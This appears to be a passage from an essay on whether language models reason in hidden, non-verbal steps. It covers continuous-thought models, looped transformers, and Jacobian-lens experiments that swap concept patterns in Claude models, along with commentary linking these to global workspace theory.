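A model that writes out its reasoning has to choose one word at each step, which turns a parallel computation into a series of statements. In 2024 Hao and colleagues removed this requirement. Their model feeds the list of numbers from its last layer back in as the next input instead of choosing a word, and they call each list a continuous thought. They trained the model by gradually replacing written steps with continuous thoughts.

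In one example from Hao and colleagues, a man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the task is to find the total distance. The first step can be either 3 × 60 = 180 metres per session or 3 × 3 = 9 sprints per week. When the researchers translated the first continuous thought into words, both 180 and 9 scored highly. A written solution would have had to start with one of them. The researchers reported that continuous thoughts did better than written steps on a logic task that required searching many possible paths, but worse on school mathematics.

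In 2025 Zhu and colleagues proved that a transformer with only two layers can use continuous thought vectors to follow many paths at once. Suppose one-way roads lead from A to B and C, from B to D, and from C to E, and we want to know whether E or F can be reached from A. In their construction, each place has its own vector, and a continuous thought is the scaled sum of the vectors for all the places reached so far.

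| Continuous thoughts so far | Places in the sum |
|---|---|
| 0 | A |
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E |

After two steps the sum contains E but not F, so the answer is E. A model that wrote down one place at a time might go to B and D first and then have to go back to try C.

The middle row can be read as a single true proposition, that B and C are both within one road of A, rather than as indecision between going to B and going to C. On this interpretation, each vector is a definite conclusion about a set of places, and the next vector follows from it. The search covers several paths at once, but its conclusions come one after another. A vector that combines several alternatives therefore need not be a contradiction or a half-formed thought. Whether it is one depends on how the later steps use it.

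The proof shows that suitable weights exist. Zhu and colleagues also found this kind of combination in a small model trained on the task, but other models trained to use continuous thoughts may work differently. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) tested this by disturbing the vectors. This had little effect on the answers, while disturbing written steps had a much larger effect. The paper concluded that the vectors acted largely as placeholders and that the models exploited shortcuts in the test questions. If changing a vector does not change the answer, the vector's content was not a premise for the answer, even if a decoder finds sensible words in it.

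Looped transformers come closer to settling than ordinary ones do. In 2025 Geiping and colleagues trained a model that starts from a random state and repeats the same block of layers many times before it outputs each token. Because the weights are the same on every repetition, the activity can approach a stable state, as it does in the room network, and for many tokens it did. For others, including some numbers in arithmetic problems, the activity followed a repeating path, and for still others it drifted steadily in one direction. The pattern was similar from different random starting states, so it came from how the model processed the token rather than from where it began.

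Geiping and colleagues hoped that such a model could reason without words. Later that year, Lu and colleagues looked for hidden steps by giving the model arithmetic problems and tracking the intermediate and final results through the repetitions. They found limited evidence that the intermediate result came first, and their findings depended heavily on which layer of the block they examined and which decoder they used to translate the model's activity into words. So far, the language model that most resembles a settling network has provided weaker evidence of intermediate conclusions than an ordinary transformer answering a question about Dallas. This may be due more to the decoders than to the model.

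### What a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues approached the problem from the other direction, by first identifying the patterns that dispose a model to say particular words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in activity at one layer alters the activity at the last layer, for the current token and later ones. In symbols,

J = average of ∂h(last layer) / ∂h(this layer)

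where h is the list of numbers for a token, and the average covers many positions in a thousand texts. Multiplying the current activity by J and converting the result into word scores gives a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to say, now or later. The averaging is there to exclude patterns that lead to a word only because of some peculiarity of one text.

The lens often finds words that appear in neither the question nor the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" ranked highly in the middle layers. The researchers then swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" patterns and left the rest of the activity unchanged. If the activity contained 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", for example, it would contain 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant" after the swap. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

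Across 50 questions of this type, such swaps produced the predicted answer in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps of the intermediate concept, such as "ant" for "spider", took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, such as "6" for "8". This suggests that the model used the animal to find the number. If the pattern for "ant" already contained some of the pattern for "6", so that swapping the animal supplied the answer directly, both kinds of swap should have worked at the same depth.

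The clearest series of steps comes from Opus 4.5 calculating (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. At first, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 all rose in the ranking together. Then 21 reached the top, 42 followed several layers later, and 49 came first only in the final layers. The circuit network's four variables also appeared in a sensible order, but only in averages over runs. For Opus 4.5, the researchers transferred activity between runs and confirmed that the numbers affected the calculation at the same depths where they appeared.

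Another experiment gives reason for caution about numbers. Gurnee and colleagues swapped countries, months, animals and number words in sentences that asked for different facts about them. The predicted answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. They suggest that the model may calculate with small numbers elsewhere in its activity, or that its working representation of a number differs from the pattern for saying it. In either case, a number can appear in the ranking even though the model uses a different form of it.

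These word patterns account for less than 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activity at any layer, but they affect its answers far more than that share suggests. For 90 questions with an unstated step, the researchers used a method other than the lens to find the activity that represented the step, then divided it into a part made of word patterns and a remainder. Swapping the first part changed the answer as predicted in 61 per cent of trials, while swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28 per cent. When they swapped the remainder but held the word patterns at their original values, the rate fell to 6 per cent, so most of the remainder's effect had come through the word patterns.

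An experiment with a Spanish passage counts against the view that the words found by the lens give the content of the whole model and the rest of the activity is just machinery. The researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the pattern for "French" while the model was processing the question. The model then gave French as the language of the passage, and Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in Spanish when asked to, and still detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text.

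The question of which language the model took the passage to be in has no good single answer. The part that controls its reports and explicit reasoning represented the passage as French, while whatever controls its writing still carried the information that it was Spanish. Combining the two would produce a contradiction that explains neither behaviour. As the readout view predicts, the content depends on which later process uses the activity.

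Information can also move from one part to the other. A model continuing a text with lines of limited width must track the length of each line, but no number words appeared in the lens while it did so, and swapping number patterns did not change where it broke the line. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, number words appeared and swapping them changed the answer. The model had the information in both cases, but put it into a form it could report only when asked for the length.

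In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and colleagues (2026) compare the word patterns to a global workspace. According to global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness that Dehaene and Naccache helped develop, the brain selects a small amount of information and makes it available to many specialized processes at once. If the comparison is right, there is special reason to count the workspace's content as what the whole system is thinking, even though it is only part of the activity. Dehaene and Naccache also point out a major difference. In the brain, feedback sustains the selected content, whereas in a transformer the content passes through the layers once.

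Asked for evidence that a content enters the workspace all at once, as it seems to in the brain, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude blends of two countries' input patterns in sentences such as one about where someone's sister wanted to travel. In the early layers, the activity changed smoothly with the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, it was nearly always close to the pattern for one country or the other. An early state therefore lies between two contents, like the halfway state between "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", and a later state has a definite one. If the model reaches a conclusion about which country the sentence mentions, this shift is a natural place to look for it.

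Even in the later layers, the lens detects several contents at once. About 25 word patterns are active at a typical position, although many are aspects of one topic. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time across all the middle layers, and one or two at any single layer.

A list of active words also leaves out how they fit together. As Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, finding "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show that the model represents that spiders have eight legs. The lens can identify only concepts that have a single token, so it would miss a thought with no short name and would list "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text, as two separate words. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who also wrote a commentary, reproduced some of the findings on a model with publicly available weights. That makes it less likely that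 the word patterns are peculiar to Claude, but a replication with the same lens cannot reveal what the lens misses.
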